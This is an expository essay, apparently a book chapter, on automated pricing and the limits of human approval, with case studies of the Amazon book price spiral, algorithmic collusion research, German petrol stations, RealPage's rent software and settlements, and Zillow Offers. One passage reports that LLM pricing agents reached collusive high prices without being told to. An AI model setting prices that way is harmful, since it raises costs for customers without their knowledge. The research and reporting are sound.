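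In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on genetics, on sale for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Used copies started at $35.54, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them, which *Amazon's $24m book* (Braverman, 2011) quotes. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

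Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Bordeebook may not have owned a copy, in which case it would have needed a margin to buy profnath's and resell it. Together, the rules multiplied both prices every day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a price doubles about every three days. A price starting at $100 would reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 in 52 rounds. The higher of the two prices Eisen first saw was exactly ten rounds below the peak, so the rules seem to have run without interruption in between.

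Whether two such rules are stable depends only on the product of their multipliers. Prices rise without limit if the product is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers who each try to be $1 cheaper than the other will also drive prices down until one of them stops. Neither seller can detect these problems by testing its own rule against a competitor whose price stays fixed.

On 18 April, somebody at profnath apparently noticed and cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook's software then automatically lowered its price to $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. Unless one of the sellers also changed its multiplier, the climb would have started again the next day. Eisen remarked that neither algorithm had a sanity check. A maximum price of a few hundred dollars would have prevented the episode.

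The mistake probably cost the sellers little, because nobody has to buy a book for $23 million. Setting a price too low can cost a seller far more, since buyers may take all the stock before anyone notices, much as one customer kept returning for Timber Hill's mispriced options. A seller who can set only one hard limit should therefore probably choose a minimum price. But sellers have little reason to check a product that isn't selling, which may be why the two prices climbed for so long.

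### When high prices last

A price of $23 million is obviously a mistake. Pricing software could do more harm by settling on a price that is 10% too high, because customers would complain but still pay it.

Competition normally keeps prices down because each seller gains by undercutting the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $600 a day at a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,500 a day until its rival responds. If the rival takes a week, the first station gains $3,500. If the rival responds after one day and both stations then charge the low price for two days, the first station gains $500 and then loses $800. Two stations that expect a quick response can therefore keep the high price without discussing it.

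People can also match rivals' prices instead of undercutting them. Airlines publish their fares through a shared clearing house, ATPCO, so they see each other's changes within hours. McCartney describes a weekend in September 1997 when several carriers raised business fares by 5%. Southwest did not, so United tried to withdraw its increase on the routes where the two competed, but ATPCO mistakenly withdrew it on all of United's routes. American and other major carriers immediately dropped their increases too. United restored the increase on its other routes early on Monday, and the other carriers restored theirs within 24 hours. At Continental, pricing staff met three times a day to review such changes, and the head of the group said they tended always to match them. Having people approve fares did little to make these airlines compete. The Justice Department considered the system legal as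 long as every posted fare was immediately for sale.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether software could learn such behaviour from nothing. They put simple learning programs in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. Each program keeps a score, Q, for every price it could charge, given the prices that all the firms charged last time. After each round it updates the score of the price it has just used:

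new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q available next round)

The number α sets how fast each program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs mostly choose the price with the highest score, but at first they also try other prices at random. They cannot communicate and are not programmed to cooperate.

The programs nevertheless ended up charging more than competing firms would. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the following rounds both gradually returned to the high price. Retaliation followed by a return to the old price looks much more like collusion than high prices alone, which could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

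The main objection is that the simulated programs needed far more rounds to learn to keep prices high than a real shop could spend testing random prices. A firm could train its software in a simulator first, but real competitors would behave differently from the simulated ones. The result also depends on the program's design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs end up much closer to competitive prices if they also calculate what they would have earned at other prices and update their scores for those prices. Many real systems are also very different from the simulated ones. The software at the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied could not have learned to retaliate against competitors, because it received no information about them.

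Newer experiments weaken the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models, which were already trained, set prices in a simulated market. The models quickly reached high prices without being told to collude, and seemingly minor changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. A shop owner writing such instructions might therefore raise prices unintentionally. However, the simulated markets had few sellers and simple customers.

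The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines them around 2017, when pricing software became widely available there. Stations have to report their price changes to a public authority, but the records don't show which stations use software. The researchers inferred this from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent or smaller price changes, or faster responses to a rival.

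Stations that adopted the software differed from those that did not, and a station might adopt it because its local market was already changing. The researchers therefore relied on decisions by the brands' head offices, which made a station more likely to adopt the software for reasons less related to its local market.

Profit margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had raised margins just by forecasting demand better, stations with no competitors should have benefited too. When only one of two stations has the software, its slower rival may still find undercutting worthwhile, or may not follow a price increase.

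The study does not prove that the software learned to collude. Some of the inferred adoptions may be wrong, and head offices may have made other changes at the same time. Fast responses could also have raised prices without any learning. Brown and MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that prices can rise above the competitive level when firms commit to rules that react quickly to each other. Competitors may also get their prices from the same supplier, which is the issue in the litigation over rent software. The result for drivers is much the same, but the remedy differs because competition law mainly prohibits agreements, and a rule that reacts quickly to a rival's price is not an agreement.

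A manager who approved every price probably wouldn't catch any of this, because each price would look sensible and profitable, and the manager's job is to make a profit. The harm falls on customers and shows up only when somebody compares many stations over months. The German researchers could do this because the law requires stations to report their prices.

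## Apartment rents: RealPage's recommendations and the auto-accept setting

Unlike German petrol stations, American landlords generally don't have to publish what their customers actually pay. But many of them gave those figures to RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommended rents to them and their competitors. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024, and later added six property management companies to the case. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The fullest description of its software is in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement. The case never went to trial, so the department's claims about the software's purpose and effects are still allegations.

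### How the software produced a rent

RealPage's two main products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, took private data from the programs that landlords used to manage leases and collect rent. The data included applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. A third product, Lease Rent Options, relied on what landlords typed in, which sometimes included competitors' private data.

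The software set rents by floor plan, a group of similar flats in one building. In outline, AIRM worked like this:

1. Two models predicted how many tenants with expiring leases would renew. One ran before the landlord had approved a renewal offer, and the other ran afterwards and used the rent offered.
2. A third model predicted how likely prospective tenants were to apply.
3. The software set a target for the number of leases to sign.
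4. It recommended a rent using a curve that estimated how demand would respond to price. The curve had a floor and a ceiling, which depended on competitors' rents.
5. Rules called guardrails could then change the result. One limited how far the recommendation could move from the previous day's. Another raised it once the floor plan reached its target occupancy.

The target in step 3 directly affects the rent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four flats are about to fall empty, and that the curve predicts four new tenants at $1,550 a month but only three at $1,600. With a target of four, the software recommends $1,550. If it cuts the target to three, it recommends $1,600, even though the market hasn't changed. A landlord acting alone would lose money, because three flats at $1,600 bring in less than four at $1,550. Holding flats back makes more sense if competitors do the same and rents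 rise everywhere. Renters alleged roughly this in a separate class action, accusing landlords of using the software to restrict supply as well as to set rents, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page from Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms.

The Justice Department also alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling is $1,700, and the best rent for the landlord is $1,350 in a weak month and $1,750 in a strong one. The software recommends $1,400 in the weak month and $1,750 in the strong one. If the two kinds of month are equally common, the average recommendation is $1,575 instead of $1,550, even though every forecast is right.

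The floor also depended on what competitors charged, so in a falling market each landlord who stopped at the floor would help hold it up for the others. The Justice Department alleged that both RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align their prices, and quoted their phrase about a rising tide and "all ships".

### How much choice managers had

The software recommended a rent for each floor plan, and a property manager could accept it or charge a different amount. The manager could also turn on auto-accept. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines this as a feature that "automatically accepts or implements the Revenue Management Product's recommended price" if the price is within set parameters, such as a maximum increase or decrease. With auto-accept on, the software operates above level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

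Auto-accept can save a lot of work. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, manages over 820,000 units, according to Courthouse News. If it used pricing software for all of them, and the software made one recommendation a day for each floor plan of 20 units, Greystar would have 41,000 recommendations to review every day. At a minute each, that would take about 85 people working full time.

The Justice Department alleged that RealPage pressed landlords to adopt auto-accept, whereas Google's operators had asked for the handover themselves. In its complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register (2025), the department also accused RealPage of making recommendations easy to accept and "more difficult and time-consuming" to decline. It described RealPage's pricing advisers, who help landlords with rents and software settings, as a check on property managers that increased acceptance.

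The handover formula in the opening section used the same review cost, w, whether the reviewer accepted or declined a recommendation. If accepting a rent instead takes ten seconds, while declining it takes ten minutes and a conversation with an adviser, a manager who thinks a flat should rent for $1,590 will probably accept a recommendation of $1,600 and decline only rents that look badly wrong. Review will then still catch large errors, but a small upward bias can get through every day.

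Questioning a manager's overrides can be reasonable. A local manager may prefer low rents because they fill flats quickly and avoid arguments with tenants, while the building's owner bears the cost. Advice becomes more worrying when the adviser also works with the owner's competitors and can see their data.

Landlords also compared their settings. According to the Justice Department, Greystar's director of revenue management gave a competitor, Willow Bridge, Greystar's standard daily and weekly limits for auto-accept on request, along with the days of the week on which it used the feature. Such limits show how quickly a landlord is prepared to change its rents, which is hard to learn from its advertisements. Landlords with the same software and limits will also tend to respond to the market at the same speed.

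The Justice Department alleged that recommendations heavily influenced what landlords did, but Rico (2025), in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, pointed out that landlords did not have to follow them. An acceptance rate can support either position, because it depends so much on what counts as acceptance. A manager who changes $1,600 to $1,595 has rejected the recommendation but still charges 99.7% of the recommended rent. Another who accepts $1,600 may have intended to charge that anyway. Under auto-accept, every rent within the limits counts as accepted even though nobody considered it.

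A better measure would be how far the recommendation moved the final rent. A landlord could measure this by asking managers to write down a rent before seeing the software's. If the managers' own figures averaged $1,540, the software's recommendations averaged $1,600 and the final rents averaged $1,590, the software would have had most of the influence, even if managers had formally rejected every recommendation.

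### Why approval may not protect competition

The Justice Department made two claims about landlords under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. It said they had agreed to share private data through RealPage and to use it, and that they had aligned the way they set rents by each agreeing with RealPage to use AIRM or YieldStar as designed. Under Section 2, it also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software, arguing that rivals could compete on equal terms only if they collected similar data from landlords.

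These claims don't depend on a landlord accepting a particular rent, because the alleged agreement comes earlier, when the landlord signs up, hands over its data and adopts the common method. When a manager later approves a recommendation, they are deciding one rent, and the recommendation already reflects what competitors are doing.

The recommendations would still cause harm if managers accepted only some of them. Suppose the recommendations are 5% above the competitive rent, and managers follow 40% of them and otherwise charge the competitive rent. Average rents still rise by 2%. They may rise further, because managers who set their own rents also look at what nearby buildings charge.

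Private data could raise rents by making landlords less likely to offer discounts. A landlord with ten empty flats might offer a discount if it knows only what competitors advertise, because they may be quietly offering discounts themselves. If the software has data showing that competitors' buildings are nearly full and their tenants are paying the advertised rent, the landlord can safely keep its own rent up.

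RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told Rico that using private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, and that the data included rents that were typically lower than the advertised ones. This is plausible in some markets. A flat advertised at $1,600 a month with one month free on a 12-month lease costs an average of $1,467 a month. Software that uses only advertised rents will overestimate what competitors charge, and may recommend too high a rent.

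The data could both lower rents where hidden discounts are common and raise them where landlords would otherwise have feared discounts that nobody was offering. The Justice Department's position doesn't depend on which effect is larger. It based the settlement partly on the principle that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' private data. This principle is easier to enforce than a rule about the effect on rents, but it would also prohibit any uses of the data that helped tenants.

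### The effect on rents

According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the plan for dividing the settlement fund in the renters' class action uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month. These estimates are weak evidence of what the software did, because they are used to divide the fund, the landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

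A simple comparison of buildings with and without the software would not be much better. Landlords who buy pricing software may own newer buildings in faster-growing cities, where rents would have risen anyway. Landlords without it may also raise their rents when nearby landlords do, which would make the comparison understate the effect. The understatement could be large where many landlords use the software. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station.

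The study of German petrol stations suggests a better design, which would test whether the effect of adopting the software depends on competitors having it too. If the software weakens competition, rents should rise most where many competing buildings use it, and more flats should stand empty. A study with this design could also test RealPage's claim about fewer vacancies.

The settlement provides another opportunity to test whether the private data raised rents, because RealPage has to stop using most of it. If the data had been raising rents, rents in cities where many landlords use the software should now fall relative to rents elsewhere. Any fall will take time to show, since American leases most commonly last 12 months. RealPage had made the required changes to its platform before the settlement, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025), so a study would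 need the dates of those changes.

### What the federal judgment requires

The judgment sets different rules for calculating a rent and for training the models that the calculation uses:

| Subject | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Data for calculating a rent | The owner's own private data and public data only, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training models | Other owners' private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases |
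| Geography | The three existing models may not identify effects in areas smaller than a state; new models trained on other owners' private data may identify only nationwide effects |
| Limits on price changes | The same percentage up and down, chosen by the user |
| Floor and ceiling | Users must be able to let rents go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Target number of leases | RealPage's software may not reduce it, except by rounding |
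| Auto-accept | Users must set their own parameters, including the maximum increase or decrease |
| Overrides | RealPage may not obstruct them, or reward anyone for accepting its rents |

One exception covers new buildings. If a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use private data from another owner's building, but only from outside the metropolitan area. It may also keep some data from market surveys it carried out before the end of September 2024.

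The training rules are looser because old data reveal less about what a competitor is charging now. They also allow rents from other owners' buildings in only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. Landlords will still share models that partly learned from each other's tenants. If these models respond to the same public information in similar ways, rents could continue to move together to some extent. (Software can also learn to keep prices high without any shared data, as the pricing experiments in the previous section showed.)

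Equal limits on rent increases and decreases matter because rents stay high for longer when the software lowers them more slowly than it raises them. If it can raise a rent by 2% a day but lower it by only 1%, a 10% increase takes five days and a 10% cut takes eleven. The landlord now chooses the limit, which must be the same for increases and decreases.

The Justice Department left auto-accept available and did not require anyone to approve each rent. That is reasonable, since managers rarely have a reason to reject a profitable rent. The new rule mainly makes landlords choose the limits themselves instead of inheriting RealPage's. On its own, this would not stop two landlords from choosing the same ones. However, the judgment classes a landlord's software settings as competitively sensitive, so RealPage's advisers are barred from sharing them with a competitor.

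The rule on overrides applies to RealPage, so an owner could still require its managers to give a written reason each time they reject a recommendation. A busy manager might respond by accepting more of the recommended rents. But the owner would be supervising its own staff, not helping a supplier to steer competing landlords in the same direction.

A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, at RealPage's expense, and the Justice Department can extend the term by up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the software's code, its training records and the way it calculates rents. This is much stronger oversight than approving rents one by one, because a biased floor is easier to find in the code than in any single recommendation. But the monitor reports to the government, which generally may not release the reports outside the executive branch, so renters and independent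 researchers may never see them.

Opinions of the settlement differ widely. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as before. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported that a group favouring tougher enforcement criticised the settlement, and that the Justice Department replied that the settlement fully resolved the problem. Taft may be right about the daily routine, because landlords can still receive a recommended rent every morning and have the software accept it. The important changes are to the data and constraints used to calculate that rent.

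### When the judgment became final

The judgment was final by 18 or 19 May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), a news summary of 18 May, refers to "preliminary approval" in its text, but the headline is almost certainly right. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May that the judge had signed off on the deal, and WSOC-TV called the document a final judgment. The timing also suggests final approval. In a federal antitrust settlement of this kind, the court decides whether to enter the judgment after the public comments and the government replies, and the government had replied by 1 May.

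The headline's reference to states is more doubtful. WSOC-TV reported that the settlement was only between the Justice Department and RealPage, and the North Carolina attorney general's office confirmed to the station that the state's case was continuing.

The judgment lasts until May 2033, seven years from its entry, but the Justice Department can end it after four years if it considers it no longer necessary. Most of RealPage's deadlines were set at 180 days from an earlier order, which the parties filed in November 2025. If the court entered that order promptly, those deadlines fell in late May 2026, within days of the final approval.

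### The landlords' settlements

Greystar's settlement with the Justice Department became final on 2 March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). Greystar agreed that from 1 April it would stop using any pricing product that relies on private data, and that it would tell the government which product it adopted instead. It also agreed to pay $7 million to nine states.

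LivCor, another large landlord, has its own pricing software. It reached a proposed settlement with the Justice Department in December 2025 and a separate one with the same nine states, also for $7 million. A judge had entered the states' settlement by 26 June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In those states, the Colorado Attorney General's *Plaintiff States' Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026) bars LivCor from training its software on other companies' private data, or on rents and occupancy pooled from buildings with different owners. If LivCor uses an outside supplier's software, that software may not include a minimum rent or a limit on price cuts unless LivCor sets it by hand without using other owners' private data. The supplier also may not require or pay LivCor to accept recommendations.

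These terms exempt products that comply with the federal RealPage judgment. LivCor can therefore use RealPage's revised software even though some of the software's models learned from other owners' old data. The judgment is now an alternative standard for a landlord that never signed it, so the quality of the monitoring matters more. More landlords may follow, since the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July 2026.

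The largest payments are in the renters' class action in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026, Judge Waverly Crenshaw gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, totalling $359,925,000. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reported the approval the next day. The class covers people who paid rent directly to the owner or manager of a building licensed to use RealPage's software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. They have until 29 January 2027 to claim. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and the case against it continues, according to the Swedish news report *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* (Realtid).

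About a third of the money will go to the renters' lawyers. After other approved deductions, roughly $222 million will remain to run the claims process and pay renters. If two million people claimed equal shares, each would get at most $111.

The payments are also small compared with the alleged harm. Greystar is paying $50 million, or about $61 for each unit it now manages. Over the 85 months that the class action covers, that is 72 cents a month per unit, while a 2% overcharge on a $1,500 rent would be $30 a month. The comparison is rough because Greystar's portfolio has changed, not every unit used the software, and much of any extra rent went to the buildings' owners. A settlement also reflects the chance that the renters would have lost. But if the overcharges were real, the software would have been profitable even for a landlord that had included this payment in H, the cost of a harmful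 action.

### State and city laws

Governors in California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed ordinances, Rico reported. The federal judgment leaves states and cities free to set different or stricter rules on private data, so software that complies with the judgment could still be illegal in some places.

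Legislators who want to go further than the judgment could ban the use of competitors' private data, but landlords could still share software that works from advertised rents, and their prices might still move together. A ban on all shared pricing software would prevent that, but it would also stop a small landlord from buying a forecast that its larger competitors can afford to develop. LivCor already has its own software, so the broader ban would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a landlord with one building.

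## Zillow: from estimating house prices to buying houses

Zillow, an American property website, published estimates of house prices for twelve years before it began buying houses at prices based on those estimates. In 2021 it bought thousands of houses for more than it later expected to resell them for, and in November it announced that it would close its house-buying business.

### From a free estimate to a cash offer

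Zillow has published the Zestimate, its estimate of a home's current market value, since 2006. A neural network calculates it from public records, agents' listings and photographs. In February 2021, Zillow (2021) reported a median error of 1.9% for homes already for sale. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, a teaching case on Zillow's failure (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), quotes a later figure of 7.49% for homes not on the market. The gap is probably so large because asking prices make the model's estimates much more accurate. Zillow says that most of the houses it bought were not yet listed, so the larger figure is more relevant here. It means that half of the estimates for unlisted homes were off by more than 7.49%, or about $26,000 on a $350,000 house.

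An error in a free estimate does little harm. The owner can ask an agent before relying on the estimate, and Zillow, which earned most of its revenue from advertising and referral fees, loses no money on the error.

Zillow Offers, which started in April 2018, bought houses for cash, made light repairs and resold them, aiming for a small profit on each. When an owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert first adjusted the Zestimate. Computer models then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow made an initial offer. This description comes from *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit by Zillow's investors. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to treat the investors' allegations as true.

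On 25 February 2021, Zillow began showing some owners the Zestimate itself as an initial cash offer. The offers covered more than 500,000 properties in 20 markets, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021). KVIA reported that owners had previously filled in a questionnaire, sometimes sent photos, and waited several days for an offer. Eligible owners could now skip these steps and the wait. The investors alleged that the change also removed the pricing expert.

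The handover was partial. According to The Real Deal's *Zillow using Zestimate to streamline cash offers for some homes* (2021), an inspector still visited after the owner had accepted and before Zillow paid, and Zillow could then adjust the price. But an inspector checks the house, and can find a leaking roof more easily than an overestimate of prices in the whole neighbourhood. Any correction also now came after the owner had accepted, when a cut might lose the sale, whereas a pricing expert had been able to change the figure before the owner saw it.

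### Why owners accept the wrong offers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm bids for 1,000 houses, each worth $300,000. Half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. Owners know their homes and can ask a local agent, so 60% of them accept a high offer and only 10% accept a low one:

| Offer | Offers made | Offers accepted | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $315,000 | 500 | 300 | $94.5 million |
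| $285,000 | 500 | 50 | $14.25 million |
| Average of $300,000 | 1,000 | 350 | $108.75 million |

The firm pays an average of $310,714 per house, 3.6% too much, although its average estimate is exactly right. Economists call this adverse selection. Competition between buyers makes it worse, because an owner with several offers will usually take the highest, which is likely to come from the firm that overestimated the most.

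Subtracting the average overpayment from every offer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the firm cuts all its offers by $12,000, and acceptance falls to 30% for the higher offers and 2% for the lower ones. It then buys 160 houses at an average of $301,125. It still overpays slightly, and it buys fewer than half as many houses as before.

An optimiser that took this into account would choose the offer b that maximises

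P(owner accepts b) × (E[V | owner accepts b] − b − c)

Here V is the resale value, and c is the cost of repairs, holding and selling, minus any fee the seller pays. An estimate like the Zestimate is meant to predict the average V for all similar houses. The formula uses the average V for houses whose owners accept, which is lower because acceptance is a sign that the offer was generous.

A fee can cover some of the difference. In the first example, a 5% fee would bring in $15,536 per house, more than the average overpayment of $10,714, but a 1% fee would bring in only $3,107. Gudigantala and Mehrotra report that Zillow cut its fee to 1% while Opendoor, its largest rival, charged 5%.

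It is unclear how much adverse selection cost Zillow. Fortune's *Zillow Offers is coming next year to Arizona, Ohio, Oklahoma and Florida* (2019) reports that nearly 70,000 owners asked for an offer in the second quarter of 2019. Zillow bought 6,512 homes in that whole year. The large gap between requests and purchases could reflect substantial selection, but many of the owners may only have been curious.

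The other difficulty is that a firm that resells houses needs to predict what they will sell for months later, while Zillow measures the Zestimate's error against the sale price on the day of sale. If the firm expects prices to rise by 1% a month and plans to hold a house for five months, it can afford to pay about 5% more than today's value. If prices then stop rising, it loses that 5%, even if its estimate of today's value was perfect. This kind of error affects every house at once, so buying more houses doesn't average it out.

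### Buying faster in 2021

Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in February 2019, wanted Zillow to buy 5,000 homes a month and reach $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years. Gudigantala and Mehrotra's figures show how far the company was from this until the summer of 2021:

| Period | Homes bought | Homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 686 | 177 |
| 2019 | 6,512 | 4,313 |
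| 2020 | 4,162 | 5,337 |
| April–June 2021 | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| July–September 2021 | 9,680 | 3,032 |

In early 2021, according to former employees whom the investors quoted, Zillow was missing its purchase targets because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. The company responded with a programme called Project Ketchup, complete with T-shirts and water bottles shaped like ketchup bottles. Between about June and August, the investors alleged, Zillow added "overlays" that raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% across all markets. (The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) gives 7% as the maximum.)

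Zillow had some reason to raise its offers. It aimed for a return within 2% of break-even on each home, but in the second quarter it made 5.76%. Paying 4% to 8% more would have brought that down to between a 2.2% loss and a 1.8% profit, almost exactly the target range. However, the second-quarter return came from homes that Zillow had bought earlier, and the chief operating officer said that a good part of it came from rising prices. When price growth slowed in the summer, Zillow was paying more for homes that were gaining value more slowly.

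Adverse selection also works over time, because a firm buys few homes when its offers are too low and owners refuse them, but many when its offers are too high. Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays and 9,680 in the third quarter of 2021, so its overpriced offers affected its results far more than its cautious ones.

Meanwhile, the investors alleged that Zillow tried to save money by cutting renovation work and paying contractors less. Many contractors refused jobs, repairs were delayed, and the company became more exposed to a weaker market. On 18 October Zillow confirmed that it had stopped making new purchases until the end of the year, and blamed a renovation backlog. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off about a quarter of its staff.

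By then Zillow owned 9,800 houses and had contracts to buy 8,200 more, according to *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021). Zillow was reportedly planning a bulk sale at an average price of around $400,000 per house. At that price, the 18,000 houses would be worth $7.2 billion, and each 1% error in their price would cost $72 million. Kahn also described a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had for sale. Their asking prices were on average 2% below what Zillow had paid, and 7% below in Austin. *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022) used public records to trace the sale of a house near Cincinnati. The owners asked for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, tried to resell the house for $366,000, and sold it three months later for $329,000.

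A hard limit on the number of unsold houses would have reduced the loss whatever the cause of the overpayment. The 2% target could not do this because Zillow learned its actual return on a house only after selling it.

### Three figures for one quarter

Press accounts of the closure often confuse three figures from the third quarter of 2021, all of which Zillow (2021) reported in its results:

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
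|---|---|---|
| Net loss | $328 million | The whole company, after tax |
| Homes segment loss | $422 million | Zillow Offers and related services, before tax |
| Inventory write-down | About $304 million | Homes bought for more than Zillow now expected to resell them for |

The write-down is part of the segment's loss, so adding the two counts it twice. Without the write-down, the segment would still have lost about $118 million. The company lost less than the segment did because its advertising and other internet businesses made a profit of $130 million.

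Michigan Public (2021) gave the $304 million write-down as the programme's loss for the quarter, which leaves out the other $118 million of losses. Kahn referred to a third-quarter charge of $540 million, which probably combines the write-down with the further $240 million to $265 million of losses that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought.

### Who overrode whom

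Barton blamed the closure on unpredictable house prices. Two other explanations seem to contradict each other. In one, Zillow trusted its software too much and stopped its analysts from correcting it. In the other, managers overrode the software to buy more houses.

Gudigantala and Mehrotra write that under Project Ketchup, Zillow prevented its pricing experts from changing the model's values and asked them to stop questioning those values, while sometimes raising its bids many thousands of dollars above the model's price. The claim that experts couldn't change the values may be too strong. A person familiar with the company told The Real Deal that Zillow did use pricing specialists to help resolve discrepancies, though the publication's article, *Humans vs machines*, concluded that Zillow had removed most human involvement.

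The two explanations are compatible because they concern different kinds of override. A pricing expert, who may know the street, adjusts the offer on one house at a time, up or down, whereas an overlay raises thousands of offers at once without using information about any particular house. A firm that restricts the experts and adds the overlay raises all its offers and loses the judgement most likely to catch an overpriced house.

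The evidence for the overlays is stronger. In 2022 Zillow admitted that it had not relied solely on algorithms, although it argued that there was no real distinction between overlays and adjustments to its models. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for a Supreme Court hearing, Zillow said it had made adjustments to avoid offering too little in a rising market, and that these began to "overshoot the mark" when price growth slowed. So the popular story that an algorithm bought too many houses by itself is wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

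Zillow and the investors still disagreed about the purpose of the adjustments. Zillow says it wanted accurate prices, while the investors said it wanted more houses. Allen Parker, then the chief financial officer, told analysts, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace." That supports the investors' account, but the two aims are hard to separate, because a firm whose model undervalues houses will buy too few of them.

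It is also unclear how much of the loss came from the overlays. Kahn reported that Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the houses it owned or had agreed to buy, which is close to the size of the overlays. But the overlays were partly meant to correct a model whose prices had been too low, and without them many owners would have refused to sell. To work out the overlays' share of the loss, we would need the model's price, the analyst's price, the final offer and the resale price for each house.

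A trial might have brought out some of those records, and a judge had scheduled one for September 2027 (Beck, 2026, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit*). But after the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026, the company said on 28 October that it had agreed to settle for $212.5 million (Corso, 2026, *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*). The case was about what Zillow had told its investors. Zillow's lawyers told the courts that the company had disclosed the risks of a business that simply didn't work out, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*.

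### How rivals fared

Zillow's competitors faced the same housing market in 2021, and Gudigantala and Mehrotra write that none of them had such poor results. This counts against Barton's explanation, since unpredictable prices should have hurt them too.

Several of these firms had kept more people involved. At RedfinNow, specialists reviewed the price analysis behind every offer, and inspectors visited every home. Opendoor employed property professionals in its pricing teams. Orchard, which lends money against the value of a customer's old home, used automated valuation for about 70% of the work and people for the rest, or when there were too few comparable sales. Its chief executive told The Real Deal that a system has to distinguish when it is confident from when it isn't. Google's cooling software discards low-confidence actions for a similar reason.

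Still, the comparison doesn't prove that human review protected these firms, because they also had more experience of buying houses and none of them tried to grow as fast as Zillow did that year. The companies themselves supplied most of the descriptions of their human checks, when Zillow's failure had made human expertise a good selling point. Gudigantala and Mehrotra add that some of the rivals were still buying houses at the time of writing, which implies that others had stopped. Studies of shop managers, covered in a later section, measure the value of overrides more directly.

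## Online advertising: from manual bids to automated campaigns

Zillow used its own software to spend its money, but advertisers on Google let Google's software spend theirs, even though Google sells them the ads. Google runs an auction each time somebody searches and shows the winners' ads beside the results. Advertisers usually pay only when somebody clicks on their ad.

Advertisers have never been able to approve each bid, because the auction ends before the results appear. They have always set rules in advance, and automation has meant letting Google's software set more of those rules.

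### From one bid per keyword to one bid per auction

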